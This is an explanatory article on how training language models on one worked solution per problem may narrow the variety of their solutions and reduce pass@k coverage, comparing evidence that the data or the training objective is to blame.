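# Survivorship bias in reasoning datasets: what happens when a model is trained on one successful solution per problem

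## What a reasoning dataset records and what it leaves out

A reasoning dataset is a collection of problems with worked solutions, used to train a language model to solve similar problems step by step. The written steps from problem to answer are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They first learn from a very large body of general text, and researchers call the model at that stage the base model. Further training on worked solutions teaches it to write out its steps before it answers.

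Many reasoning datasets hold a single correct solution for each problem. A student who had seen only one finished solution per exercise would know little about the failed attempts, the other possible methods, or why the writer chose that method. The concern is that training on such data makes models more accurate on a first attempt but narrows the range of solutions they produce and makes them too confident in the one they pick. Researchers disagree about how much narrowing occurs and whether the data or the training method causes it.

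### From problems to training examples

Building a reasoning dataset starts with collecting problems. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites, and the rest from sources as varied as science olympiads, the LSAT and the probability section of Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared 21 sources of mathematics questions, some written by people and some by language models, and took all their mathematics questions from one of them.

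People wrote the solutions in MATH (7,500 competition problems for training) and GSM8K (7,473 grade-school word problems), two older datasets that researchers still use. Builders of newer datasets usually send each question to a stronger model, the teacher, and store the trace and answer it returns. Training on a teacher's traces is called distillation.

Many pipelines then apply a correctness filter, or rejection sampling, which generates several candidate solutions and keeps only those whose final answer matches the known one. For *Shape of Thought*, for example, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem and sorted them by final answer. They then randomly picked one correct solution and, for comparison, one incorrect solution, which most pipelines would discard. On GSM8K they ended up with 6,913 correct traces for 7,473 problems, so some problems were missing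 from the correct set. Because the filter checks only the final answer, it also keeps traces that reach the right answer despite a faulty step.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early form of this filter in *STaR*, where a model of six billion parameters built its own training data. They showed it a few worked examples, had it write a rationale for every problem, and discarded each rationale that ended in a wrong answer. They then trained the original model on the rest and repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

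Zelikman and colleagues also found that, with the filter, the model stopped improving once it could solve no new problems, because it learned nothing from its failures. They therefore showed the model the right answer, let it reason backwards to a justification, and stored that justification without the hint. This brought hard problems back into the dataset, but the stored solutions did not show that the model had been given the answer.

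Finally, the builders decide how many of the remaining solutions to keep for each problem, often one. They then train a model to reproduce these solutions token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They may start from a base model or, as in *s1*, from one already trained to follow instructions.

### Three things that go missing

Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from cases that passed a selection and ignoring those that were rejected or unrecorded. The usual example comes from the Second World War, when Wald estimated the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that came back. His memoranda from about 1943 were reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). Hits on the most vulnerable parts were rare on returning planes, because planes with such hits tended not to return. Casselman, in *The Legend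 of Abraham Wald*, found little documentary support for the popular story that Wald persuaded the air force to armour the engines, though a wartime colleague did leave an account of the reasoning.

Wald could correct for the lost planes because he knew how many had set out. A file that holds only questions, traces and answers doesn't record how many attempts were made. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) uses "survivorship bias" in reasoning data to mean that the model sees one or a few successful paths per problem, but not the reasons for choosing those paths over others.

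A school problem shows what a reasoning dataset can leave out. A farmyard has chickens and rabbits, with 20 heads and 56 legs in total. How many rabbits are there?

One solver lets c be the number of chickens and r the number of rabbits, and writes c + r = 20 and 2c + 4r = 56. Halving the second equation gives c + 2r = 28, and subtracting the first leaves r = 8. Another supposes that all 20 animals are chickens, which would make 40 legs, 16 too few. Each rabbit has two more legs than a chicken, so there must be 8 rabbits. A third divides 56 by 4 and answers 14, failing to account for the chickens' legs.

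Suppose the dataset keeps the equations.

- **The failed attempt** is gone. The correctness filter removed the answer 14, and with it a demonstration that the leg count alone does not settle the question.
- **The other method** is gone as well, although it was correct, because the builders kept one solution per problem.
- **The reason for the choice** was never there. One could give reasons: equations carry over to problems with more unknowns, while the supposition is quicker to do in the head when there are only two kinds of animal. But the trace opens with "Let c be the number of chickens" and carries on from there.

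These losses arise at different points in the pipeline, so fixing one may not fix the others. Switching off the correctness filter restores wrong attempts, but with one trace per problem, the dataset still lacks a second method. Keeping several correct solutions may restore other methods but still leave the model without any explanation of when to use each. Nguyen and colleagues emphasize this missing explanation most. They define a decision point, or fork, as a step at which several continuations look viable and the text so far does not determine which to take. The opening of the rabbit problem is one example. A fork can be as small as choosing the next algebraic manipulation or as large as choosing between arguing in words and writing a Python program.

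Reasoning datasets often still contain some failed attempts. In some traces the writer backtracks, stopping with a "wait" or "let me check" to revisit an earlier step and try something else. A correctness filter keeps such a trace if its final answer is correct, so it removes only the failed attempts from which the writer never recovered.

### One solution or sixteen

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, describe "one problem, one solution" as the common way to train for reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues write that most problems come with one or a few traces. MATH and GSM8K fit that description, since both consist of problem-solution pairs. There are large exceptions, and two well-known datasets from 2025 differ widely in how many traces they include per problem.

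The dataset behind *s1*, s1K, has 1,000 questions, each with one trace from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions, removed badly formatted items, and kept 384 questions from collections they already trusted. From the others, they removed every question that either of two existing models could solve. They filled the remaining places from the 24,496 questions left by repeatedly picking a subject area at random and then a question within it, favoring long traces. This gave the dataset diversity of topic, across 50 subject areas, but not of solutions to the same question. They didn't filter for correctness, because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than a set of right answers, and their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct.

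Such a small dataset appealed to people because training on it raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American high-school competition, from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples took more than fifty times as much computing time and reached 53.3%, which is hardly a clear gain over 50.0% on a test of that size.

Guha and colleagues built OpenThoughts3, a dataset with 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in coding and 100,000 in science. The mathematics examples cover 53,125 problems with 16 solutions each, all generated by one teacher model, QwQ-32B. The team tested 1, 4 and 16 answers per question. For mathematics, 4 did best and 16 came second, but the team chose 16 because it let them make a larger dataset from the same questions.

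OpenThoughts also tested whether to filter the answers. Each filter was applied separately to 63,200 generated answers, and a model was trained on 31,600 of those that remained. The model trained on mathematics answers that a GPT model had approved averaged 61.4% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for one trained on a random half of the answers. No filter beat using all the answers, so OpenThoughts3 does not filter them. An earlier dataset from the same project, OpenThoughts-114K, did discard traces with wrong answers.

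Neither dataset simply pairs each problem with one correct solution. s1K has one solution per problem, but nearly half of them are wrong. OpenThoughts3 has sixteen unfiltered solutions per problem, all from the same teacher, so they may not use sixteen different methods. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in Parallel with Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) uses an intermediate design, with four traces for each s1K question drawn from a pool generated by several teachers.

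### What the training loss rewards

During SFT the model reads a problem together with the recorded solution up to some point, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a problem x with recorded solution y₁, y₂, …, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ are the model's adjustable parameters, p is the probability the model gives to a token, the sum runs over the tokens of the solution, and E is the average over the dataset. The loss is low when the model puts high probability on each next token in the recorded solution. It does not depend on whether the answer is right, and putting probability on a different continuation does not lower it, even if that continuation would have worked equally well.

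Suppose that on the rabbit problem, a model starts with probability 0.5 of opening with equations and 0.5 of opening with the supposition, and that each opening is a single token. If the dataset contains only the solution with equations, the loss at that token starts at −log 0.5, about 0.69, and falls to about 0.11 once training has raised the probability of equations to 0.9. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of the supposition falls to 0.1, even though nobody judged it wrong.

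If the dataset had contained both openings for this problem in equal numbers, the same change would have raised the average loss. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives an average loss of (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20, against 0.69 for an even split. The formula on its own therefore gives the lowest loss when the model matches whatever mix of openings the data contain for that problem. Real training makes many passes over many problems, most of which have no second solution to counteract the first, and much of the dispute is about whether the data or the objective is to blame for what happens there.

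### Pass@k and coverage

A test with one attempt per problem would not detect the change just described, since both methods give 8, so researchers sample many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independently sampled answers to a problem is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Coverage, or pass@k at large k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many samples.

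The usual way to estimate pass@k goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose a group of five, and 56 of those groups consist entirely of failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, about 0.78, while pass@1 is 0.2. Averaging over all problems gives the score for a benchmark.

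*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that the formula with C(n, k) is unbiased. Using the measured accuracy directly, as in 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67, gives an estimate that is too low on average.

Pass@1 can rise while coverage falls. A model that solves every problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt has a pass@1 of 0.3 and a pass@16 above 0.99. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 0.5 on both. Training that turned the first model into the second would raise pass@1 and cut coverage by about half. Several groups have reported coverage shrinkage, a fall in pass@k at large k while pass@1 rises, after fine-tuning for reasoning.

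If people ask the model once and take the answer, a rise in pass@1 is good news. Coverage matters when they sample repeatedly and can recognise a success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a coding model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. It solved 15.9% of them with one sample each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. In coding and formal proof, a machine can check each candidate, so one success in 250 samples is enough.

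Where no checker exists, a common substitute is majority voting, which samples several solutions and takes the most frequent final answer. The model s1.1, a successor to *s1*, was trained on one trace from the teacher DeepSeek-R1 for each of its 1,000 questions. Jia and colleagues report that it scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME with single attempts and 70.3% with a vote among six. A model can evidently still produce usefully varied solutions after training on one trace per question. But voting helps only to the extent that wrong attempts give different answers while correct ones agree, so it can't fix a mistake that all six attempts share.

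Varied attempts also matter after SFT, which often prepares a model for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL). In RL, the model trains on its own attempts and receives a reward whenever an automatic check finds the answer correct. If every attempt at a problem follows the same failing route, there is no success to reinforce, a difficulty similar to the one Zelikman and colleagues met when their model stopped solving new problems. Ju and colleagues therefore argue that a model overfitted to one solution path explores poorly during RL and can get stuck with a mediocre strategy. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in practice depends on how often the model still departs from its usual route, which has to be measured in training runs.

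## The case that the data cause the narrowing

Most of the researchers who first reported that reasoning models lose coverage blamed reinforcement learning, arguing that a model rewarded for a few successful routes will end up producing little else. Other groups then found the same loss after SFT alone, which uses no reward. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm may not be the root cause, and they look for the cause in the data instead.

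Nguyen and colleagues' claim concerns the steps within solutions as well as the number of solutions in a dataset. Reasoning traces contain steps where the writer chose one of several possible continuations without giving a reason. They argue that training on such steps makes a model settle on one continuation without good reason too. They tested this on an artificial puzzle, where they could add or remove the choice, and on school mathematics problems with solutions in two styles.

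### The decision-point hypothesis

Nguyen and colleagues call a decision point a "fork-in-the-road pattern" when the trace leaves out the reason for the choice. By their definition, the text before it lacks the information "for models to learn to uniquely determine a single path". Because the definition concerns what models can learn, a step can count as a fork even when a careful reader could work out the right continuation from the problem, as long as the training examples do not let the model learn how.

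*Reasoning modes*, a web article by the first author, gives Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as an example. Euclid multiplies together any finite list of primes and adds one. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the new number's prime factors must be missing from the list. The rest is routine once the reader has this number, but nothing earlier in the proof explains why anyone would think of constructing it. A model that learns to reproduce the proof therefore learns the step without the thinking that led to it.

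The hypothesis is that a model trained on many such steps learns to choose a path based on incidental features of the problem, such as its wording or the order of its parts, rather than learning a general way of choosing. Its attempts at a problem then cluster on some of the available paths, and pass@k falls at large k.

A model that cannot tell which path to take could still take each of them some of the time. Explaining why it might not requires returning to the training loss and distinguishing two ways a dataset can narrow a model.

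### Skewed choice and memorised choice

A dataset can narrow a model through skewed choice, which happens when its curators prefer one method. Suppose that, for problems like the one about chickens and rabbits, 95% of the solutions open with equations and 5% with the supposition that all the animals are chickens. A model that imitates this dataset faithfully will use equations in 95% of its attempts. Eight attempts at a problem would include the supposition at least once only about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). With 64 attempts the chance is 96%, so the model can still produce the rarer method but may need many attempts to do so. Balancing the dataset would correct this.

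Balancing the methods across a dataset does not stop a model from memorising which method goes with each problem. Suppose two methods are equally common across the dataset, but each problem comes with only one of them. A model that faithfully imitated the dataset as a whole would choose each method half the time, preserving both. Its loss at the decision point would be −ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on every problem.

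The model can reach a lower loss than that because almost every problem in a dataset has its own wording, which lets the model tell them apart. If it learns that the farmyard problem goes with equations and a problem about coins goes with a supposition, it can put nearly all its probability on the recorded opening each time, and the loss at that token falls from 0.693 nearly to 0. While any of that loss remains, further training can reduce it by making the model remember more of these pairings.

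When the dataset has both methods for every problem, the model cannot lower its loss this way. The farmyard problem appears once with equations and once with the supposition, so recognising it does not help the model predict the opening. As in the earlier calculation with both openings in the data, a 50/50 split already gives the lowest average loss, so training keeps the model there.

The harm therefore comes from the combination of one method per problem and memorisation. A model that could not tell the training problems apart, or had not trained long enough to remember them, could not predict the recorded opening, so it would stay at 50/50 even with one method per problem.

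Memorising the training problems matters mainly if it changes how the model handles new ones. Older work on image classifiers suggests that it does, and that a model certain about the problems it remembers would not be undecided about new ones. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort photographs into animals and objects after labelling 30% of the cats as objects. They trained it until it made no errors on the training set, wrong labels included. On new photographs, the network labelled roughly 30% of the cats as objects, while its labels for other animals were largely unaffected.

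The overall proportion of labels carried over to new cats, although the network still gave each cat only one label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of this for the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training example, and they suspect that neural networks behave similarly. By analogy, a language model might solve a new word problem with the method used for the most similar problem in its training data. It would then use a balanced mix of methods across a benchmark but favour one method on each problem. The analogy is loose because Nakkiran and Bansal did not study language models and looked only at which label a classifier chose, not at how probable it made the alternatives.

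### What a firm choice costs

The harm is easiest to see when only one of two branches leads to the answer and the model cannot predict which. If the model takes each branch half the time and makes no other mistakes, its pass@1 is 50%. Eight attempts all fail only if every one takes the wrong branch, so its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%.

Another model might put 99% of its probability on one branch, chosen arbitrarily for each problem. That branch is right on half the problems, and there the model nearly always succeeds. On the other half, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is only 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The model's pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@8 is about 54%. With 32 attempts it reaches only 64%, while a model that splits its probability evenly between the two branches reaches nearly 100%.

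Commitment of this kind does not change ordinary accuracy, so it can't explain the rise in pass@1 that usually comes with shrinking coverage. If both happen during the same training run, the model must also be improving at something else, such as arithmetic or learning which branch is right on some of the problems.

### A puzzle with one fork

For a controlled test, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a task from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) that was designed to expose a weakness in how language models learn. In the task, several paths run outwards from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections in scrambled order and gives the centre and a goal, and the model has to write out the path between them, starting at the centre. Only the first step is difficult. After that, each point has just one connection leading outwards, so the model can look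 up the next point without using the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such graphs until they reproduced every training answer. On new graphs of the same shape, the models picked the first step at random, so with d paths they were right about one time in d. The models, including small ones trained from scratch, learned the task when the training answers ran backwards from the goal to the centre, because only one path leads back from any goal.

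In the version by Nguyen and colleagues, the points are variables and the connections are sums. In a small example, n is 10 and the task is to find x. One branch starts with m = n + 12 and continues through k to h, while the other consists of l = n + 19, j = l + 17 and x = j + 2. Starting from n, one can compute either m or l, but only l leads to x. A forward solution computes n = 10, l = 29, j = 46 and x = 48. The decision point comes when it writes l instead of m, and nothing in the solution explains that choice. A reversed solution starts at the target and substitutes: x = j + 2 = l + 19 = n + 38 = 48. It involves no choices, because each variable has only one definition.

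The actual problems had two branches of ten steps each. Nguyen and colleagues generated 6,400 problems for training and 1,000 for testing, and trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, for 16 passes over the training set. One copy of each model learned from forward solutions and another from reversed solutions to the same task.

With reversed solutions, both models quickly came close to perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose throughout training. Pass@k at larger k rose and then fell, and the drop was bigger for larger k. The models also became very confident at the fork, whether or not they took the right branch.

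This is the pattern we would expect if the model had memorised which branch to take. The forward solutions contain exactly one path per problem, the two branches are alike in form, and coverage falls only after several passes over the data. The comparison with reversed solutions is harder to interpret, because reversing a solution removes the fork and also turns a problem that requires a search into one that doesn't. A model that solves nearly every problem on its first attempt can't show a meaningful loss of coverage. Its high score shows that it learned an easier procedure, but is little evidence of whether a model trained on data without forks would still use several routes.

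### Stating a reason for the branch

Nguyen and colleagues saw part of this problem and ran a control. They kept the forward order of computation but put a short rationale before it that named the branch and gave a reason for taking it. If the forward order or the difficulty of the sums had caused the fall in coverage, coverage should still have fallen with the rationale in place.

The narrowing disappeared. The Qwen model's pass@32 was 0.99 after one epoch and 1.00 from the second epoch to the sixteenth. EvoLM-1B went from 0.94 to 1.00. Pass@1 rose as well, from 0.74 to 0.93 for Qwen and from 0.32 to 0.80 for EvoLM.

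The rationale, however, also lists the whole path from the target back to the fork. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues print, the target is s, and the rationale states that s depends on p, l, m, f, g, v, w, k and o, and that the choice is therefore branch o. To produce this list, the model has to trace the path backwards one definition at a time, exactly as in a reversed solution but without the sums. It then only needs to copy the last letter to name the branch.

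So the control teaches the search along with the reason, and it brings back the reversed direction it was supposed to exclude. The pass@1 figures fit this reading. A model that was undecided between two branches would be right about half the time, but Qwen was right 93% of the time, so it had learned to find the correct branch.

With the same problems and loss function, changing the written solutions was enough to prevent the fall in coverage. This still supports the claim that missing information at the decision point matters. It does not show that giving a reason without the search would have had the same effect. Testing that would require a rationale of similar length that identifies the right branch without showing the search that led to it.

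The control is also of limited use outside puzzles. The graph has a correct branch and a procedure for finding it, so a trace can include the procedure. Both openings of the farmyard problem lead to the answer, so someone who starts with equations may have no such procedure to write down.

### Reordered prompts and reinforcement learning

If a model's choice of branch depends on memorised or incidental features, changing those features should change the choice. Nguyen and colleagues reordered the definitions in a prompt without changing the problem, for example by placing m = n + 12 before n = 10. Reordering could shift the models' probabilities at the fork considerably, sometimes enough to make them take the other branch.

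The model's sensitivity to order is evidence against a general method of selection, which would choose the same branch in any order. It doesn't prove that memorisation made the model rely on incidental features, because a model that had partly learned to search, and searched some arrangements better than others, would also be sensitive to order. But this sensitivity fits poorly with the idea that the model has stopped considering the other branch because it has learned to tell which one is right.

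Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the graph experiment with RL. They first trained models for one epoch on either forward or reversed solutions, then applied GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces the better ones. During RL, coverage shrank in the models first trained on forward solutions but held up in those first trained on reversed ones.

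They take this to mean that the structure of the data matters under RL too, and the contrast between the two starting points does suggest that the loss requires an unresolved fork. But in the RL stage the models trained on their own attempts, which could take either branch, rather than on a fixed set of solutions with one path per problem. The memorising of recorded choices described above therefore can't explain the narrowing in that stage, unless the rewarded attempts count as a new dataset that the algorithm builds as it goes. The reversed models also began close to the ceiling, as they had under SFT.

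### Whether the graph result is about data at all

Bachmann and Nagarajan, who invented the task, instead blame the training objective, specifically the practice of showing the model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. The later steps of a path are easy to copy from the connections in the prompt, so the model learns them first and can then learn about the path as a whole only from the first step. They argue that more examples would not help. In some of the easier settings, models learned the task when they had to predict the whole path without seeing its earlier steps. This points to the objective as a rival explanation, but the two explanations overlap on the graph task, because the objective makes the search hard to learn and a model that has not learned it can still reduce its loss by memorising.

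Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives the best evidence that models fall back on memorising. He trained small models from scratch on two million graphs, far more than the 6,400 problems in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, and reshuffled the connections at every epoch to make memorising harder. In 11 runs for each number of branches from two to five, no model learned the forward task. In all of those runs, the loss on the training graphs fell below the loss on held-out graphs, the usual sign of memorising. All the runs with reversed paths succeeded.

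Frydenlund then paired each graph in the data with a copy that had a different goal, and so a different correct first step. This resembles showing a problem with more than one path. A model could no longer do well by remembering which first step went with which graph. With three, four or five branches, the training and held-out losses no longer diverged in any run, although the models still did not learn to find the right branch. With two branches, the number that Nguyen and colleagues used, the models still memorised.

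So changing the data without changing the objective can stop memorisation, at least in some settings. Frydenlund also found that much of the difficulty comes from how the prompt presents the graph. When he listed each path's connections together and in order, and put the question before the graph, every run learned the forward task. The solutions still ran forwards, with one path per problem and no reason given for the first step. Whether a step meets the definition of a decision point therefore depends on what the model can learn to read from the prompt as well as on what the solution leaves out.

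The difficulty is also specific to graphs that are new in every prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that models can find the first step when they have memorized one fixed graph during training, and warns against applying conclusions from one situation to the other. School mathematics partly resembles both situations, since the problem is new but the model also uses methods it already knows.

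### Prose or code

The experiment on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, is closer to real training data. It also better fits the idea of a decision point, because a model can solve these problems by reasoning in words or by writing a short Python program, and the problem rarely determines which method to use.

Nguyen and colleagues took code solutions from OpenMathInstruct-1 and prose solutions from OpenMathInstruct-2, two public collections, and kept only those for GSM8K questions. They built two training sets, each half prose and half code. Each problem came with only one style in the first set, which they used to test dataset-level diversity, and with both styles in the second, which they used to test problem-level diversity. They then sampled 64 solutions to each GSM8K test question at several points during training.

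With dataset-level diversity, pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@k at larger k rose at first and then dropped sharply. With problem-level diversity, performance was stable, with only a small drop at larger k. Both sets had equal amounts of prose and code, so an imbalance between them cannot explain the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the share of the model's attempts that used code on each test question. After training with dataset-level diversity, the questions split into two clusters, one answered mostly in code and the other mostly in prose. With problem-level diversity, most questions received a mixture. This is the paper's most direct evidence for memorised choice, because a model that had learned only the overall 50/50 proportion would have mixed the styles on every question. Instead, the model roughly kept the overall balance while favouring one style on individual questions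 it had never seen, much as Nakkiran and Bansal's classifier did with cats.

Strongly favouring one of two workable styles does less harm than strongly favouring one of two branches when only one is right, but it can still reduce pass@8. For example, a model might solve a question 40% of the time in prose and 2% of the time in code. If it mixes the styles evenly, each attempt succeeds 21% of the time, and pass@8 is about 85%. If it uses one style 99% of the time, pass@8 is 98% when that style is prose and 18% when it is code. If the favoured style is arbitrary, pass@8 averages 58%, while pass@1 still averages 21%. Pass@8 does not fall on questions where both styles work equally well, so the overall loss depends on how often the styles succeed on different problems.

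Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, which is from a different family and several times larger than most of the other models. Under dataset-level diversity, its questions again separated into code and prose during training, and its coverage fell. Under problem-level diversity, the model largely avoided both the separation and the fall in coverage. The finding therefore does not seem to be specific to one small model.

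### Were the two training sets otherwise equal?

The paper gives the ratio of prose to code in the two training sets, but does not state whether the sets had the same number of distinct problems or the same number of examples. This matters because the obvious ways of building the sets match only one of these numbers. With 1,000 problems, a set with one solution per problem has 1,000 examples, while a set with one solution in each style has 2,000. If both sets were limited to 1,000 examples, the set with both styles would have only 500 distinct problems.

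If the set with both styles had twice as many examples, its models were trained on more solutions and updated twice as many times per epoch. The additional solutions alone might have supported coverage, but the extra updates would have been expected to reduce it, because coverage fell with longer training on the other set. If the set instead had half as many distinct problems, its models were trained on less varied subjects and repeated each question more often, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

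Neither imbalance obviously explains why the test questions separate into two clusters in one case and not in the other, so the finding about one-sidedness is fairly safe. The size of the gap in pass@k is less certain. A stricter comparison would give every problem two solutions in both sets, with each problem's solutions in the same style in one set and in different styles in the other. The sets would then have the same number of problems and examples, and differ only in how the styles are arranged.

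*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) cites this result as empirical motivation for a training method that asks a model for five solutions to each coding problem in turn, each different from those before it, and then trains the model on all five. A control model was trained on the same number of solutions per problem, but each was generated independently. On three coding benchmarks, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts rose by 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points with the deliberately different solutions, and changed by between −3.4 and +1.8 points in the control.

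With equal numbers of problems and examples, varying the solutions to each problem made a large difference. But Fithian and colleagues took their control solutions from the model's own usual output, so training on those solutions could change little. They also didn't test a condition in which outside curators assigned each problem a single method. The experiment therefore supports the practical advice more than the memorised-choice explanation.

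### Many epochs, small models and short solutions

Memorised choice requires a model to remember individual problems, so the number of epochs matters. Sixteen is high compared with the figures that Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) list for well-known models in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*: two epochs for Olmo 3, two or three for DeepSeek-R1, five for *s1* and 15 for LIMO, which also used a small curated dataset. A model that goes through two million traces twice has much less opportunity to learn an arbitrary choice for each problem than one that goes through 6,400 traces sixteen times. If the hypothesis is right, models trained for many epochs on small curated datasets should be most at risk.

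Kopiczko and colleagues tested repetition directly, and their results do not fit a simple version of the hypothesis. They trained each model for a fixed number of updates on long traces from stronger models, using either many traces seen once or few traces seen many times. With 1,600 traces seen 32 times instead of 51,200 seen once, a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model predicted all of the training tokens correctly, up from 76%. Its average accuracy on two years of the AIME and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 17% to 39%, and the share of questions it solved at least once in a few attempts rose from 40% to 74%.

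Models that had completely memorised the training set therefore also had much higher coverage, partly because models trained for one epoch often failed to finish. Only 24% of their attempts ended within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and unfinished attempts gave no answer. Such a large rise in the completion rate could hide a lot of narrowing. Kopiczko and colleagues did find that the models became more certain in their token predictions on held-out text as the number of epochs rose. They also sampled only 16 attempts per AIME problem and four per GPQA question, and shrinking coverage is easiest to see with more attempts.

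The results for another of their models, Qwen3-8B, are closer to what the hypothesis predicts. Between 16 and 32 epochs, the share of training tokens it predicted correctly rose from 98% to 100%. Its accuracy fell from 37.6% to 36.2%, and the share of questions it solved at least once fell from 70.9% to 61.6%. The 32-epoch run also used half as many distinct traces, so the drop cannot be attributed to memorised choices alone. The safest reading of these experiments is that repetition can help a model more than any narrowing hurts it, at least until the model has memorised the training set.

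These results may also not hold for larger models. The graph experiments used models of half a billion and one billion parameters, and the largest model that Nguyen and colleagues trained on prose and code had about seven billion. Stronger models might learn the search that these ones missed, and a choice that a model can resolve is not a fork under the definition. But where several methods are equally good, extra ability doesn't help a model predict which one was recorded, and it may well make memorising the choice easier.

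The tasks also make early mistakes unusually hard to recover from. In a forward solution to the graph puzzle, one wrong variable name at the start sends the model down a branch that never reaches the target, and the training solutions contain no examples of turning back. GSM8K solutions are short too. Many current reasoning models, by contrast, write traces of thousands of tokens, in which they can drop an approach and try another within a single attempt. A firm first choice does less harm when such a model can recover from it, but that requires training traces that contain recoveries.

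## The case that the training objective causes the narrowing

Nguyen and colleagues changed the solutions and kept the training loss the same, while other researchers have done the opposite. These researchers suspect that the narrowing comes from the standard SFT loss, cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model puts more probability on the recorded solution, however confident the model already is. On this view, training will narrow a model even when the dataset contains several methods, or when there is only one right answer to learn.

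### Accuracy rises and coverage falls

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested it on 500 others. They trained it to give the final answer without a reasoning trace and measured pass@k after each of four epochs.

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
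| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With each epoch, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. Given 256 attempts per problem, the model solved about two-thirds of the test problems after one epoch and fewer than half after four. A 70-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern.

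This is hard to explain if missing methods cause the narrowing, because each problem has only one right answer and the dataset contains it. However, a bare answer also leaves out the whole derivation. A model that can't do the derivation without writing it out has a range of plausible numbers to choose from, and nothing in the text before the answer shows which is right. This resembles the missing reason at a decision point, but on a larger scale.

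If the missing derivation matters, coverage should hold up better when the training examples include one. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on MATH's worked solutions. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.0% after three and 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% and then slipped to 60.9%, a drop hardly larger than the margins of error. They did not report results beyond 64 attempts for this version, and more attempts might have revealed a larger decline. Still, the steep fall in the table comes from a kind of training that reasoning datasets do not use, so it is a poor guide to how large the effect is in models trained on traces.

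### Why certainty costs coverage

Accuracy and coverage cannot conflict on a single problem. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which rises whenever p rises. They can conflict across two problems, as Chen and colleagues show with a small example. One model always answers the first problem correctly and the second incorrectly, so it scores 50% however many attempts it has. Another answers each problem correctly with a probability of only 0.1, but its pass@N is higher than the first model's from seven attempts onward.

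Chen and colleagues also proved an upper and a lower limit on how much probability a model should put on its top-ranked answer to maximise pass@N. Both limits fall as N grows. The proof assumes that the answers a model ranks higher are right at least as often as those it ranks lower, which was roughly true of their model on MATH.

Suppose a model has two candidate answers for each problem, and its first choice is right on 90% of problems and its second choice on the other 10%. With one attempt per problem, it should always give its first choice. With two attempts, it should give its first choice 90% of the time, and with ten, about 56% of the time. Compared with always giving the first choice, the 56% strategy raises pass@10 from 90% to 99.9% but lowers pass@1 from 90% to 55%. The right amount of confidence therefore depends on the number of planned attempts, which ordinary training doesn't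 take into account.

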